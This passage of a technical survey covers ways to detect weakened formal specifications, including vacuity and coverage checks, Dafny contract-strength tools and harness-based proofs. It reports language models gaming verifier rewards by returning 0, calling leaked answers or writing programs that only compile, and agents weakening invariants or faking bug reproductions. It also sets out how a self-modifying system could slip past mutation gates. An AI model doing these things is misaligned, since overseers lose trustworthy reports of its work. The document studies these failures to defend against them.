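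One example is a small system that satisfies G(grant1 implies F grant2), meaning that every grant to one user is followed by a grant to another. Flipping the value of grant2 in the state where the second user gets the required grant makes the formula fail. Removing the state where grant1 occurs leaves the formula vacuously true. In another state, the second user gets an extra grant, and neither flipping that grant nor removing the state has any effect. The formula does not require the two users to get the same number of grants, and the designer may or may not have intended that.

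As for cost, the obvious method runs the model checker once per state. For the branching-time logic CTL, one run takes time proportional to the size of the system, so the total grows with the square of that size. The 2001 paper offers two improvements:

- A symbolic algorithm handles all the mutants at once by computing with pairs of states, where one member of the pair records which state has the flipped signal. This doubles the number of variables in the data structure, whose size can grow exponentially with that number in the worst case.
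- A divide-and-conquer algorithm leaves the signal's value blank in half of the states and works out as much of the verdict as it can. If the formula already comes out true, no state in that half is covered. Otherwise the algorithm splits the half in two and continues from the work already done. For n states, the average time is proportional to the cost of one run times log n.

That average is only a rough guide because it is taken over random assignments of true and false to the signal, which real circuits do not resemble. Hoskote's measured times are more reassuring, since coverage took about twice as long as verification in the worst of the six cases.

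### Vacuity and coverage as one idea

Ball and Kupferman describe vacuity and coverage checks as two uses of mutation. A vacuity check mutates the specification, and if the system satisfies the mutated version, part of the original specification has no effect on the result. A coverage check mutates the system, and if the mutated system satisfies the specification, part of the original system is uncovered. In terms of the inclusion L(M) ⊆ L(S), a vacuity check shrinks L(S) and a coverage check alters L(M). The desired result in both cases is that the inclusion no longer holds.

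Vacuity checks and coverage can detect the same fault. The 2001 paper notes that if a signal has no influence on whether the specification holds, no state is covered with respect to that signal. Edit 1, which makes R apply only when the fault flag is up, therefore produces both a vacuity alarm and zero coverage. Coverage also detects Edit 3, the deletion of R, which a vacuity check cannot. The system can still be mutated after R is deleted, and coverage falls from 50% to zero. Coverage would not have fallen if the specification had also contained the looser G(stop implies F halt), because that requirement would have kept the same two states covered.

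*A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) puts both checks into a single theory of mutations to finite-state systems. It also treats faults as mutations. A fault-tolerant circuit is supposed to keep meeting its specification after a fault, so a surviving mutant may be a sign of good design. The paper studies relations and orders among mutations, and uses a case study to show that these can help generate tighter specifications automatically.

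One such order follows from the inclusion. If every behaviour of one mutant is also a behaviour of another, then any specification that kills the first also kills the second. For example, one mutant controller might never halt, while another may or may not halt after each stop signal. The second can do everything the first does, so it is at least as easy to kill. Once a specification has killed the first, killing the second adds no information. A score can therefore be high merely because the list contains many easily killed mutants.

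### Three mutants of the controller

Consider three ways to break the controller, in each of which the fault flag stays down as before:

- Mutant A halts one step late.
- Mutant B never halts.
- Mutant C enters the mode "paused" where it should enter "stopped", and never stops.

The table shows the result for each under R and after each of the four edits. The last column gives the unmutated controller's state coverage, using the original definition with "halt" as the observed signal.

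| Requirement | A: late | B: never | C: paused | Killed | State coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: G(stop implies X halt) | killed | killed | killed | 3 of 3 | 50% |
| Edit 1: G((stop and fault) implies X halt) | survives | survives | survives | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Edit 2: G(stop implies F halt) | survives | killed | killed | 2 of 3 | 50% |
| Edit 3: R deleted | survives | survives | survives | 0 of 3 | 0% |
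| Edit 4: "halt" also means paused | killed | killed | survives | 2 of 3 | 50% |

All four edits lower the number of kills, including Edit 2, which the vacuity check missed, and Edit 4, which it caught only if it expanded the definition of "halt". The survivors also show which requirement an edit removed or weakened, because A survives once the deadline is gone and C survives once pausing counts as halting.

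This works because anything that satisfies a specification also satisfies a weaker one. A mutant that survives the old specification also survives the weakened one, so weakening can never raise the score on a fixed list of mutants. If the old specification kills a mutant and the new one does not, the new specification permits something that the old one prohibited. Such an alarm always reflects a real loss, though the engineer may have intended it.

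The requirements have to be compared mutant by mutant. The total is two for both the requirement after Edit 2 and the one after Edit 4, but only the later one allows a controller that pauses forever.

The old and new specifications must also be tested against the same mutants. A gate should not make its mutants from the program it has just received if the program and the specification change together. For example, the imaginary controller from the previous section satisfies the requirement after Edit 1 by obeying only the stop signals that coincide with the fault flag. Suppose it is broken in the same three ways, so that it halts late, never halts, or pauses. The edited requirement kills all three mutants, because each fails when signal and flag coincide. The gate would record 3 of 3 both before and after the change, even though the machine now ignores most stop signals. The edited requirement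 would have killed none of the original mutants.

Even with a fixed list of mutants, the comparison can find a loss only if some mutant displays it. With B as the only mutant, R and the requirements after Edits 2 and 4 all score 1 of 1 and look equally strong. None of the three mutants includes all the behaviours of another, so a requirement that kills B may not kill A or C. The standard mutations come close to using B alone. Flipping "halt" to false in a state removes the halt there without delaying it or turning it into a pause, so R, Edit 2 and Edit 4 all get 50% in the last column of the table. Fixing "halt" at 0 throughout has exactly the same effect as B. To catch Edit 2, someone has to think of including a mutant that halts late.

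The self-modifying system should not choose the mutants itself. If it does, it can fill the list with variations on B and then loosen the deadline. It could achieve the same result through legitimate options in coverage tools. Hoskote's estimator, for example, lets the user declare "don't care" states, where the signal's value is irrelevant, and excludes them from the calculation, so whoever lists those states can raise the coverage of almost any specification to 100%.

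A self-modifier that can read the list can get around it, even if it doesn't choose what goes on it. For example, it could add an exception to R for any stop signal that arrives exactly 1,000 steps after the previous one. The new requirement is weaker than R but still kills A, B and C, since each of them also fails on ordinary stop signals. A vacuity check of every part would flag the exception as long as the program still obeyed R, so it is worth running both checks. But if the same change also made the program use the exception, it would pass both.

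A longer list of mutants can catch more weakened specifications, and a list of every possible mutant would catch them all, because any behaviour that an edit newly permits is produced by some possible mutant. But using a prover to check whether the new specification implies the old one is simpler than building such a list, and a failed proof can provide the missing mutant as a counterexample.

### Mutants that nobody should kill

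Some mutants, which testers call equivalent, behave exactly like the original. For example, a mutant of the controller might ignore stop signals while the fault flag is up. Because the flag never goes up, the mutant has the same behaviours as the controller, and no specification that the controller satisfies can kill it. Unless somebody finds and removes equivalent mutants, they limit the score that even the best specification can reach. In finite systems, a tool can find them by comparing each mutant's behaviours with the original's, though this may take a great deal of computation. For programs in general, no algorithm can always decide whether a mutant is equivalent. Hoskote's mutants largely avoid the problem because flipping an output in a reachable state visibly changes the system's behaviour. The problem does arise with changes to internal signals, where, as Chockler and colleagues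 note, low coverage may mean that the system contains redundant parts.

A more serious objection is that coverage penalises freedom deliberately left in a specification. R does not specify when the machine should start again. The additional requirement that brought coverage to 100% makes the machine restart as soon as a step passes without a stop signal, but a safety engineer might well prefer it to wait for a person, in which case the specification with the higher score is the worse one. Hoskote recommends 100% coverage for every primary output and every significant signal, excluding "don't care" states. Chockler and colleagues were warier of requiring such a close fit, and rejected a rival method by Katz, Geist and Grumberg because a system passes it only if it matches the most general system the specification allows. They argued that specifications should be much more abstract than the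 things they describe.

In practice, this kind of freedom leaves many mutants uncovered, meaning that they still satisfy the specification. In *Attention-based Coverage Metrics*, Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman write that computation is no longer the main obstacle to using coverage, because algorithms can reuse most of the work of model checking. They attribute the slow adoption of coverage in industrial tools partly to the overwhelming number of uncovered mutants, many of them false alarms. Users who have to sort through these may start to ignore coverage reports altogether.

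They answer the objection by ranking mutants by how much attention the designer gave to the part that changes. In the full version, each output value is a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means the designer very much intended the signal to be true, −1 means the designer very much intended it to be false, and 0 means it does not matter. A mutation moves a value closer to 0, and the tool reports a gap if the truth value of the whole specification, now also a number, hardly changes. This would distinguish behaviour the designer deliberately left open from oversights, but designers do not normally record such numbers, and Ben-David and colleagues call the need for them a serious drawback.

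They therefore estimate attention from the design itself, assuming that designers change a signal only when they have a reason to. This assumption has some support, because changes in signal values are the main source of power consumption in chips and designers try to save power. One resulting measure, stuttering coverage, flips a signal throughout a whole block of steps in which it keeps the same value. Suppose every request must eventually get a grant, and the grant signal stays up for three steps. If the signal is flipped in only one of those steps, the other two still satisfy the requirement, so ordinary coverage reports three gaps. Stuttering coverage avoids these false alarms because it flips all three steps together, which makes the requirement fail.

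Ben-David and colleagues tried this on a model with more than 100 properties of a PCI bus, which connects the components of a computer. One property required that a unit with permission to use the bus eventually starts a transaction. The tool found a behaviour with three transactions in which the middle one, from cycle 9 to cycle 17, could be removed without violating the property, because a later transaction satisfied it. Ordinary coverage would have reported each of those cycles separately. This is a single encouraging example, and they left experiments on how much the method shortens the lists to future work.

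Stuttering coverage would also catch Edit 2, which ordinary state coverage misses. Hoskote's definition counts a state as covered if at least one behaviour exposes the flip, whereas the algorithm for stuttering coverage reports a gap if at least one behaviour hides it. Under R, no behaviour hides the flip, because every halt answers a stop signal at the previous step. After Edit 2, a behaviour with two stop signals some time apart can hide it, because the first halt can disappear and the second will satisfy "eventually" for both signals. The tool would still miss Edit 4, since it flips "halt" regardless of how "halt" is defined. The PCI example suggests that many legitimate "eventually" requirements would produce the same gap report as Edit 2.

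The other measure, frequency-based coverage, adds less for this controller. It assumes that designers care about the signals that change often. One of its mutations fixes a signal at 0, and the tool reports a gap if the specification can still hold in some behaviour where the original signal changed at least once in every window of k steps. Stop signals can come and go freely, so "halt" can change that often and the filter does not hide the controller's gaps. But fixing "halt" at 0 amounts to mutant B, so the tool would report a gap after Edits 1 and 3 and miss Edits 2 and 4. Both measures also rely on the program's behaviour as evidence of the designer's intentions, but a self-modifying system rewrites its own program.

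## Measuring how much a program's contract says

Most of the checks described so far work on finite models. Ordinary programs handle lists of any length and numbers of any size, so their specifications are usually contracts, made up of preconditions and postconditions, and a prover has to reason about all inputs at once. Much of the recent work on thin contracts uses Dafny. A Dafny programmer writes the contract next to the code, along with loop invariants (statements that must hold each time round a loop), and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets the contract. When one method calls another, the solver uses only the second method's contract, not its code.

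### Mutants that still verify

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied mutation to these contracts. Their tool creates mutants of a Dafny program, runs the verifier on each one and reports those that still verify. In their opening example, a method returns the elements that two arrays have in common. The postcondition requires every returned element to be in both arrays, but does not require the method to return every shared element. Without the "if" block that collects the elements, the method always returns an empty list and still verifies.

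To decide which changes to make, the researchers collected 147 mutation operators from testing tools for C#, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Python. They kept 30 after removing those that did not fit Dafny's syntax, duplicated others or could never change a program's behaviour. The remaining operators make changes such as replacing an arithmetic or comparison operator, altering a constant or deleting a statement. The researchers also read 1,475 apparent bug fixes from 112 public Dafny projects and created ten more operators that reproduce the mistakes they found, such as using the wrong variable of the right type or swapping two arguments.

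The tool produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, with each mutant paired with its original. Most of the programs came from a public benchmark, and the others included industrial code from Amazon's encryption library and a Dafny version of the Ethereum virtual machine.

| Outcome | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Killed | 76,517 |
| Survived | 30,459 |
| Invalid program | 10,996 |
| Timed out | 486 |

On average, a program's specification killed 82% of the mutants that gave a clear result. Of the survivors, 19,424 were in methods with no postcondition, where survival is unsurprising, and 11,035 were in methods that had one. The second group was too large to read in full, so the researchers chose 24 files at random, and one person spent eight hours on the 284 survivors in them. Of these, 77 pointed to a weak contract, 50 remained unclear, and 157, more than half, were false alarms because they behaved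 exactly like the original program.

The 77 useful survivors came from only five contracts. One was for inserting a value into a binary search tree. It required the result to be a valid tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so an insertion that does nothing would verify. Language models had written the other four programs for an earlier study. Other researchers had already found three of those four weaknesses, which at least confirms that the survivors pointed to real weaknesses. The number of survivors didn't reliably show how much a contract left out. A contract that allowed an empty list in place of all the shared elements had only 2 survivors, while a nearly identical one had 11.

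*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier tool, mutates the contract instead, much as a vacuity check does. It tries slightly different versions of the specification, discards those that are weaker or equivalent, and reports any under which the original proof still passes. Each reported version rules out something that the original specification permits but the program never does. *IronSpec* combines mutation with hand-written tests and a simple check for outputs that the postcondition leaves unconstrained. Together, these methods found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems. Mutation gave the first hint for two of the ten. The check for unconstrained outputs led to the most striking case, in Amazon's encryption library, where the contracts for encryption and decryption accepted methods that return a single zero byte whatever the input.

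Goldweber and colleagues classed 13 of the 25 surviving mutants from real systems as false alarms, about half, which is similar to MutDafny's rate. Their overall rate was lower, at 13 of 61, because the other 36 survivors included no false alarms. Many of those came from small examples with deliberately planted bugs.

Survivors can also help in writing contracts. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives them as feedback to a language model, which strengthens its contracts for C programs until they reject enough faulty variants.

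### Proving that only one answer is allowed

Silva and colleagues deal with false alarms by requiring evidence for every verdict. For a contract with postcondition Q, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the contract permits on input x:

A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }.

They call a contract strong if some input satisfies its precondition and A(x) has exactly one member for every such input. They call it weak if A(x) has two or more members for at least one such input.

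Consider a method that returns the maximum of a non-empty list, with two possible contracts:

- Contract 1: the result is at least as large as every element.
- Contract 2: the same, and the result is in the list.

For the list [3, 7, 5], Contract 1 permits 7 and every larger number, while Contract 2 permits only 7. The same holds for any non-empty list. Suppose y and z both satisfy Contract 2. Both are in the list, and each is at least as large as every element in it, so each is at least as large as the other. So y and z are equal, and Contract 2 is strong.

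Their tool, DafnyCert, looks for a proof of this kind first and for a counterexample second:

1. It writes a small program that calls the method twice on equal inputs, and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the method's contract, so a proof covers any two results the contract permits.
2. If the proof succeeds, the tool adds "assert false" at the end, like Certora's basic check. If Dafny can prove that too, the precondition is contradictory and the tool rejects the result.
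3. If the first proof fails, the tool generates up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition and runs the original method on them.
4. It uses MutDafny to create mutants, keeps those that verify against the unchanged contract, and runs them on the same inputs.
5. If a mutant's output differs from the original's, the tool records the mutant and the input as a certificate of weakness, which anyone can check by running Dafny.

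Contract 1 fails at the first step. A mutant that adds one to the result just before returning it still verifies, because a number at least as large as every element remains so when it increases. On [3, 7, 5] the original returns 7 and the mutant returns 8, and this difference is enough for the certificate. Another mutant might also update the running maximum when the next element equals it. That mutant verifies under both contracts but always returns the right answer, so DafnyCert discards it, whereas MutDafny would list it for someone to examine.

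Much cruder mutants are often enough to expose a weak contract. One operator, which replaces the entire method body with default values, exposed 69% of the 431 weak contracts in a sample on its own. In one example, a method was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap was too large, but its contract required only that the answer not be negative. The mutant always returned 0, which satisfied the contract. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original returned 462.

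Silva and colleagues ran DafnyCert on 3,910 verified methods from two sets of programming exercises. It left 340 undecided, which they settled later.

| | Strong | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified automatically | 515 | 3,055 | 3,570 |
| Left undecided at first | 72 | 268 | 340 |
| All methods | 587 | 3,323 | 3,910 |

For the 72 strong contracts, Dafny usually failed within seconds because the proof needed extra steps, most often induction. For 107 of the 268 weak contracts, the tool found no input that satisfied the precondition. For another 145, it found inputs, but no surviving mutant gave a different output on any of them. For the other 16, it could not generate inputs or mutants at all. Silva and colleagues settled four of the 340 by hand and gave the rest to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which completed them for about $90. A separate validator confirmed that the agent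 had not changed the method or contract, rejected any unproved assumptions and ran Dafny again.

Weak contracts made up 85% of the total, but this is not an estimate for industrial software, because the methods are exercises and the makers of the larger set asked a language model for weak contracts as well as strong ones. The share of weak contracts among those labelled "strong" is more informative. In the larger set, 359 files with a single method had that label, and 252 of their contracts (70%) were weak. Human annotators labelled the smaller set and did much better, but about one in ten of the contracts they called strong was also weak.

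The undecided cases also show that a mutation score alone is a poor measure of a contract's strength. For 324 of them, the tool had a score but no certificate, and it called a contract weak if any mutant survived. This rule was barely better than guessing. Of the 72 strong contracts, 61 had surviving mutants, all equivalent to the original, while 21 weak contracts killed every mutant.

### Contracts with several right answers

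Like coverage, uniqueness penalises freedom that a programmer left in a contract on purpose. Suppose a method returns the position of the largest element in a list. For [7, 3, 7], the first and third positions are both correct, so DafnyCert would rate an accurate contract as weak. The programmer could make the contract strong by requiring the first such position, but this would rule out an otherwise correct program that searches from the other end. A route planner has the same problem when two routes are equally short. The test does not apply to randomised methods, because one program may give different outputs on the same input.

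A strong contract can also require the wrong thing. In the human-labelled set, one contract permitted exactly one output for each input, but it was not the one the task description asked for.

Uniqueness has two further limitations as a test for weakening. First, its only verdicts are strong and weak, so a contract that already permits two answers can lose any number of requirements and still be labelled weak. Second, the test ignores inputs outside the precondition. Suppose the method that finds the position of the largest element gains a precondition that all elements of the list are different. Only one position is now correct, so the contract's label changes from weak to strong. But the new contract is weaker than the old one, because it no longer guarantees anything about [7, 3, 7]. An acceptance gate that required strong contracts would therefore give a self-modifier a reason to exclude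 inputs that have more than one permitted answer.

### A proof about one caller

When a library has several functions, a proof may also depend on the order in which a program calls them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore, explains how the project worked and argues that many of the project's theorems cover too little.

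The project used these libraries' existing fuzz harnesses, so nobody had to write contracts for them. A fuzz harness is a small test program that passes random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes. The project compiled each harness and its library into one program that would crash on an invalid memory access. Software then generated the theorem that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB. Claude wrote the proof, typically around 600,000 lines, and a proof checker checked it.

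If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. But an agent could also satisfy the theorem with a patch that stops the program from doing anything. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every patch. It found hundreds of bugs across 239 harnesses, including some that appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to find.

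A fuzz harness typically makes one fixed sequence of calls. *Pre-QED* illustrates why this is a problem with a small library that has open, read and close functions. The read function is supposed to shorten any request for more data than the buffer has left, but it mistakenly compares the request with the buffer's total size. The harness opens a buffer, reads from it once and closes it. On the first read, the amount left equals the total size, so the proof succeeds. Another program could legally read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte buffer. Its second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end.

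In effect, the harness is a very strict precondition: open, read once, close. The researchers constructed this example, but they also report finding new bugs when they tested real libraries with wider harnesses. They do not give a number, so it is hard to say how often proofs with narrow harnesses hide a bug.

Their wider harness is meant to represent every program that uses the library correctly. Several agents build it:

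1. The main agent reads the code and documentation and lists the rules for legal use. Some concern order, such as reading only while a buffer is open. Others concern data, such as never requesting more bytes than the caller has room for.
2. A second agent writes a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions, in which each pair of bytes selects a function and an argument. The harness keeps track of whether a buffer is open and skips any call that would break a rule.
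3. A third agent writes the ordering rules as temporal formulas, and spot checks and a language model acting as judge assess them.
4. A final step checks that the harness and the formulas agree. The researchers then review the result by hand.

The theorem is still that the program never crashes, but it now applies to any legal sequence of calls. It is false for the example library, so trying to prove it would expose the bug. If a rule is missing from the first step, the harness may crash because of a caller's mistake, and if there is an extra rule, the theorem covers fewer callers than it should.

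The researchers built such harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which have more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness of that size. They measured coverage as the share of a library's functions that appear in the harness. Coverage averaged 89.3%, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. For the data-format library cJSON, it rose from 6.5% to 100%.

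*Pre-QED* acknowledges that this measure does not account for the order of calls or the circumstances in which they occur. In the example, the fuzz harness already calls all three functions, so it would score 100% and still miss the bug. The wider theorems also have not yet been proved. Proving them requires an invariant that describes the library's state after any number of legal calls, whereas a proof about a fixed sequence can follow the program from call to call. The researchers have released the harnesses as open challenges.

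### Comparing a contract with its predecessor

Like a vacuity check, each of these tools examines only the current contract or harness. A gate would also need the old version, including the definitions it used, from somewhere the self-modifier cannot write. Suppose the old contract has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the new one has P′ and Q′. An implication check can then ask for proofs of two statements, for all inputs x and outputs y:

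- P(x) implies P′(x), so the new contract covers every input that the old one did.
- P(x) and Q′(x, y) together imply Q(x, y), so on those inputs it permits no new outputs.

Changing Contract 2 to Contract 1 fails the second test because 8 becomes an acceptable answer for [3, 7, 5]. The precondition that all elements must be different fails the first test on [7, 3, 7].

IronSpec already generates a similar proof task to find and discard mutated specifications that the original implies. A gate would have to check the reverse, that the edited specification implies the original, and reject the edit if the proof failed. Goldweber and colleagues compare the overall specification, not only the part that changed. A gate should do the same, since the changed part may be on the "if" side of a requirement.

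The prover will sometimes fail even though the implication is true. DafnyCert looks for a proof, then a counterexample, and leaves the case undecided if it finds neither. This approach would suit a gate well. A counterexample would be a program that verifies against the new contract and an input on which its output violates the old one. The gate could refuse undecided edits and let the self-modifier supply the missing proof steps, since a validator would check them. The 336 certificates from the Claude agent suggest that this is practical for small methods, though industrial contracts may be much harder.

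Comparing mutation scores before and after an edit is less reliable in Dafny than in a model checker, because the loop invariants stay in the mutated program. Suppose an edit drops "the result is in the list" from the maximum method's postcondition but keeps it as a loop invariant. A mutant that stores an element plus one inside the loop breaks the invariant, so Dafny rejects it. The mutant therefore counts as killed under both the old and new contracts, even though its results satisfy the new one. For a fair comparison, each mutant would need its own invariants.

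With a harness, the gate would have to check that the new version permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. Otherwise, a self-modifier could add a rule that a program may read only once after opening a buffer. The crash would become unreachable and the proof would succeed, while function coverage stayed at 100%. Ordering rules like those in the example describe a finite set of states, so a program can compare the old and new rules automatically. Here it would report that the new harness no longer covers "open, read, read". For the data rules, the gate would need a proof like the one for preconditions.

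## Language models rewarded for passing a verifier

Most of the weak contracts in the last section were oversights. Under reinforcement learning, exploiting such an oversight can become the easiest way to get a high score. A language model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and each update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier is an attractive scorer because it works automatically and covers every input. However, it accepts any program that meets the contract, so training favours the programs that meet it most easily, even if they do nothing useful.

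### Programs that return zero

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny versions of ordinary programming problems. Each task had an English description, a contract and an empty method body. Tan used 618 tasks for training and another 265 to measure progress. The model wrote eight programs at a time for each training task. A program earned 1 point if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing otherwise.

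Tan expected some cheating, so the scoring program compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals before awarding any points. It gave zero to any program that changed them or used a command such as "assume false" to get around the verifier.

The average score on the 265 tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, then slipped to 53.9% by the end of training. Because of the partial credit, 58.1% is not quite the share of programs that verified, but that share must have been at least 53%. Tan then read the model's answers to the five tasks that the training software had logged at each checkpoint. They had become short and repetitive, and three patterns stood out:

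- **Weak postconditions.** One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative. The model returned 0.
- **Leaked answers.** Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its postcondition required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), a function that the same file defined as ab − a − b + 1. The model called the function.
- **Programs that only compile.** The model settled on templates that reliably earned the 0.1 points.

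Tan gives no frequencies for these patterns, and five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the rise they explain.

Only the cowbell task had a weak specification. The farm program is correct on every input, and its contract permits only one answer, so DafnyCert would classify the contract as strong. The farm task failed as an exercise because the model was supposed to work out the calculation itself.

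The cowbell contract was already weak when training began, and the model only had to find a program that exploited the weakness. Nobody had edited the contract, so comparing it with the original version would show no difference. A vacuity check would also miss the problem, because the proof fails when "result ≥ 0" is replaced with "false". Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden command, so a program that returns 0 counts as an honest success. A mutation test would have exposed the problem, because a program that returns 1 also verifies.

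### Training on cleaner tasks

Tan next tried to remove the bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark that had supplied the first set, rating each from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, and on how much of the answer it gave away. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and 1 for difficulty, and tolerated some leakage. This left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the same source as the first experiment, although some of the others may just have been too easy.

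The same kind of training was much less successful on the filtered tasks. The average score rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of training. Tan then switched to a model with 30 billion parameters and allowed it four attempts per task, showing it the verifier's error messages after each failure. By the end, this model solved 31.1% of the test tasks.

As Tan acknowledges, the rise from 9.7% to 31.1% does not isolate the effect of the error messages, because the model, the number of attempts and the reward all changed together. The first figure is also an average score, while the second is a success rate. A more informative comparison is with the larger model before training, which solved 5.4% of the tasks with the same four attempts. Repairs contributed little to the larger model's success, since 87 of the 90 solutions in the logged test runs verified at the first attempt.

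Some of those successes may still depend on contracts that require too little. The filter relied on one language model's judgement, and Tan notes that the rules against cheating cannot fully detect such contracts.

### Accepted programs without a postcondition

Every method in Tan's tasks at least came with a contract. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues examined a pipeline that Li and colleagues had published in 2025, in which a language model writes the whole Dafny program, including the contract, and software translates the result into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten programs for each problem in three sets of programming exercises, including HumanEval.

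| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that passed the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The gate in the last row tests the program's text and is meant for pipelines that keep the specification and the implementation in separate files. It lists the predicates and functions that the specification file declares, and accepts a method if at least one of its postconditions mentions one of them. This takes less than 10 milliseconds because it does not involve the prover.

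A meaningful contract can fail the gate. For a method that doubles its input, "result = 2x" is a complete postcondition, but it fails because it mentions nothing from the specification file. A postcondition can also pass by naming a predicate defined as "true". The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful contracts. The result is clearer for the 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs that have no postcondition. Dafny may have proved that such a program terminates and stays within its array bounds, but nothing general about its answer.

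Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric, not the pipeline, for this gap. The example in Li's prompt is a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program full of "expect" statements that specify the correct results for sample inputs. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Opus 4.7 copied this format, so 99.1% is not the share of programs proved to give the right answer. Most of the code was probably right, though, since 92.6% of its HumanEval programs passed the standard tests.

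No reward encouraged this model to write empty contracts. But if a developer used Dafny's acceptance as the reward here, the model would already earn almost all of it, and adding a postcondition could only make a program harder to verify.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own pipeline, which rejects any component that fails the gate, on two sets of Rust problems. In the first set, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) in the second. A contract that misses part of the requirement could explain such failures, but so could an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests. Vempaty and colleagues do not try to separate these causes.

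### Running a postcondition on wrong answers

Testing the program can also miss a thin contract, because the program may be correct anyway. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, test the postcondition directly. Their benchmark contains 1,006 competitive-programming problems with contracts, Rust solutions and proofs. Their tool, Post2Exe, translates a postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and reports whether the postcondition holds for them. The test then has three steps:

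1. Generate valid inputs, and run a trusted solution on them to get the right outputs.
2. Produce wrong outputs for the same inputs, by running mutants and flawed solutions or by altering the right outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs.
3. Run the translated postcondition on each wrong output. If it accepts one, the postcondition is incomplete.

In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it did not require each position to be −1 or non-negative. Human experts had reviewed the contracts for such gaps, but the test still found 60 incomplete postconditions. Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions, and people checked the rest by hand.

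This approach avoids one weakness of mutation testing in Dafny, where a leftover loop invariant can kill a mutant that the postcondition would have allowed. Post2Exe doesn't prove anything about a mutant, so the invariants don't matter. It needs a trusted solution to identify the wrong outputs, and it cannot find a gap that appears only on inputs nobody generated.

Vempaty and colleagues took their second set of Rust problems from this benchmark. They removed the programs that failed hidden tests and put the remaining 1,316 through the benchmark's full evaluation, which runs Post2Exe on the postcondition and requires the precondition to match a reference. Only 535 (40.7%) passed. All 1,316 had already passed verification and the hidden tests, so the other 781 probably failed because of their contracts. If so, the hidden tests had revealed only a small part of the problem. Some of those contracts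 may have been too strict rather than too loose.

### Models that fit every trace

The agents in *Specula* write a model of a system's code and a set of invariants, which are properties that should hold in every state. To check the model M, they record traces of the running code and test whether each trace is in L(M), the set of behaviours that M permits. The model serves as a specification in this test, and the weakest possible model, which permits every behaviour, always passes.

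According to the paper, agents rewarded for matching traces tend to remove conditions on when an action may happen, add extra transitions, or hard-code the values from a particular trace. For example, a voting rule that lets a server vote for any candidate will reproduce every recorded election. Agents may also weaken the invariants. The paper describes this behaviour from experience and does not measure how often it occurs.

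*Specula* counters it with a second check. Whenever an agent repairs the model, a model checker tests the new version against the invariants, so L(M) must be large enough to contain the traces and small enough to satisfy the invariants. In one case, the code kept identical copies of a log on several servers. To match a trace, an agent changed the model so that a server always overwrote the end of its log when a message arrived. The new model fitted the traces, but the model checker found that a delayed message could erase an entry the servers had already committed. The correct repair overwrites only entries that conflict with the message.

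With both checks in place, the obvious remaining shortcut is to weaken the invariant. *Specula* allows agents to revise invariants, but only if they cite evidence from the code, its comments or the project's history. Agents revised invariants in 36 of the 48 systems, and some revisions were clearly right. In one network operating system, an agent had assumed that two gateways would never both be on standby. The model checker kept finding legitimate exceptions, and the agent needed four revisions to get the invariant right.

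The agents judge whether the evidence is good enough. They must also reproduce every suspected bug in the real code, but this tests only the bugs that are still reported, and weakening an invariant stops the report. The safeguard also depends on agents following instructions. When the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the weaker Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage. Sonnet correctly gave up on 33 and faked reproductions of the other six by putting the running system into an illegal state, which the instructions prohibited. Opus did not do this.

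### Specifications written from faulty code

*Specula* treats the system's own code and documents as the ground truth, and 87% of its invariants cite the code or its comments. This could go wrong if the code is faulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this risk on C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave each of three models 903 faulty programs with their English requirements, without mentioning that the programs were faulty, and asked for a specification for each one. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject the faulty program.

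| Model | Syntactically valid specifications | Accepted the faulty program | Copied the fault | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 (16.9%) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 (13.5%) | 36 | 33 |
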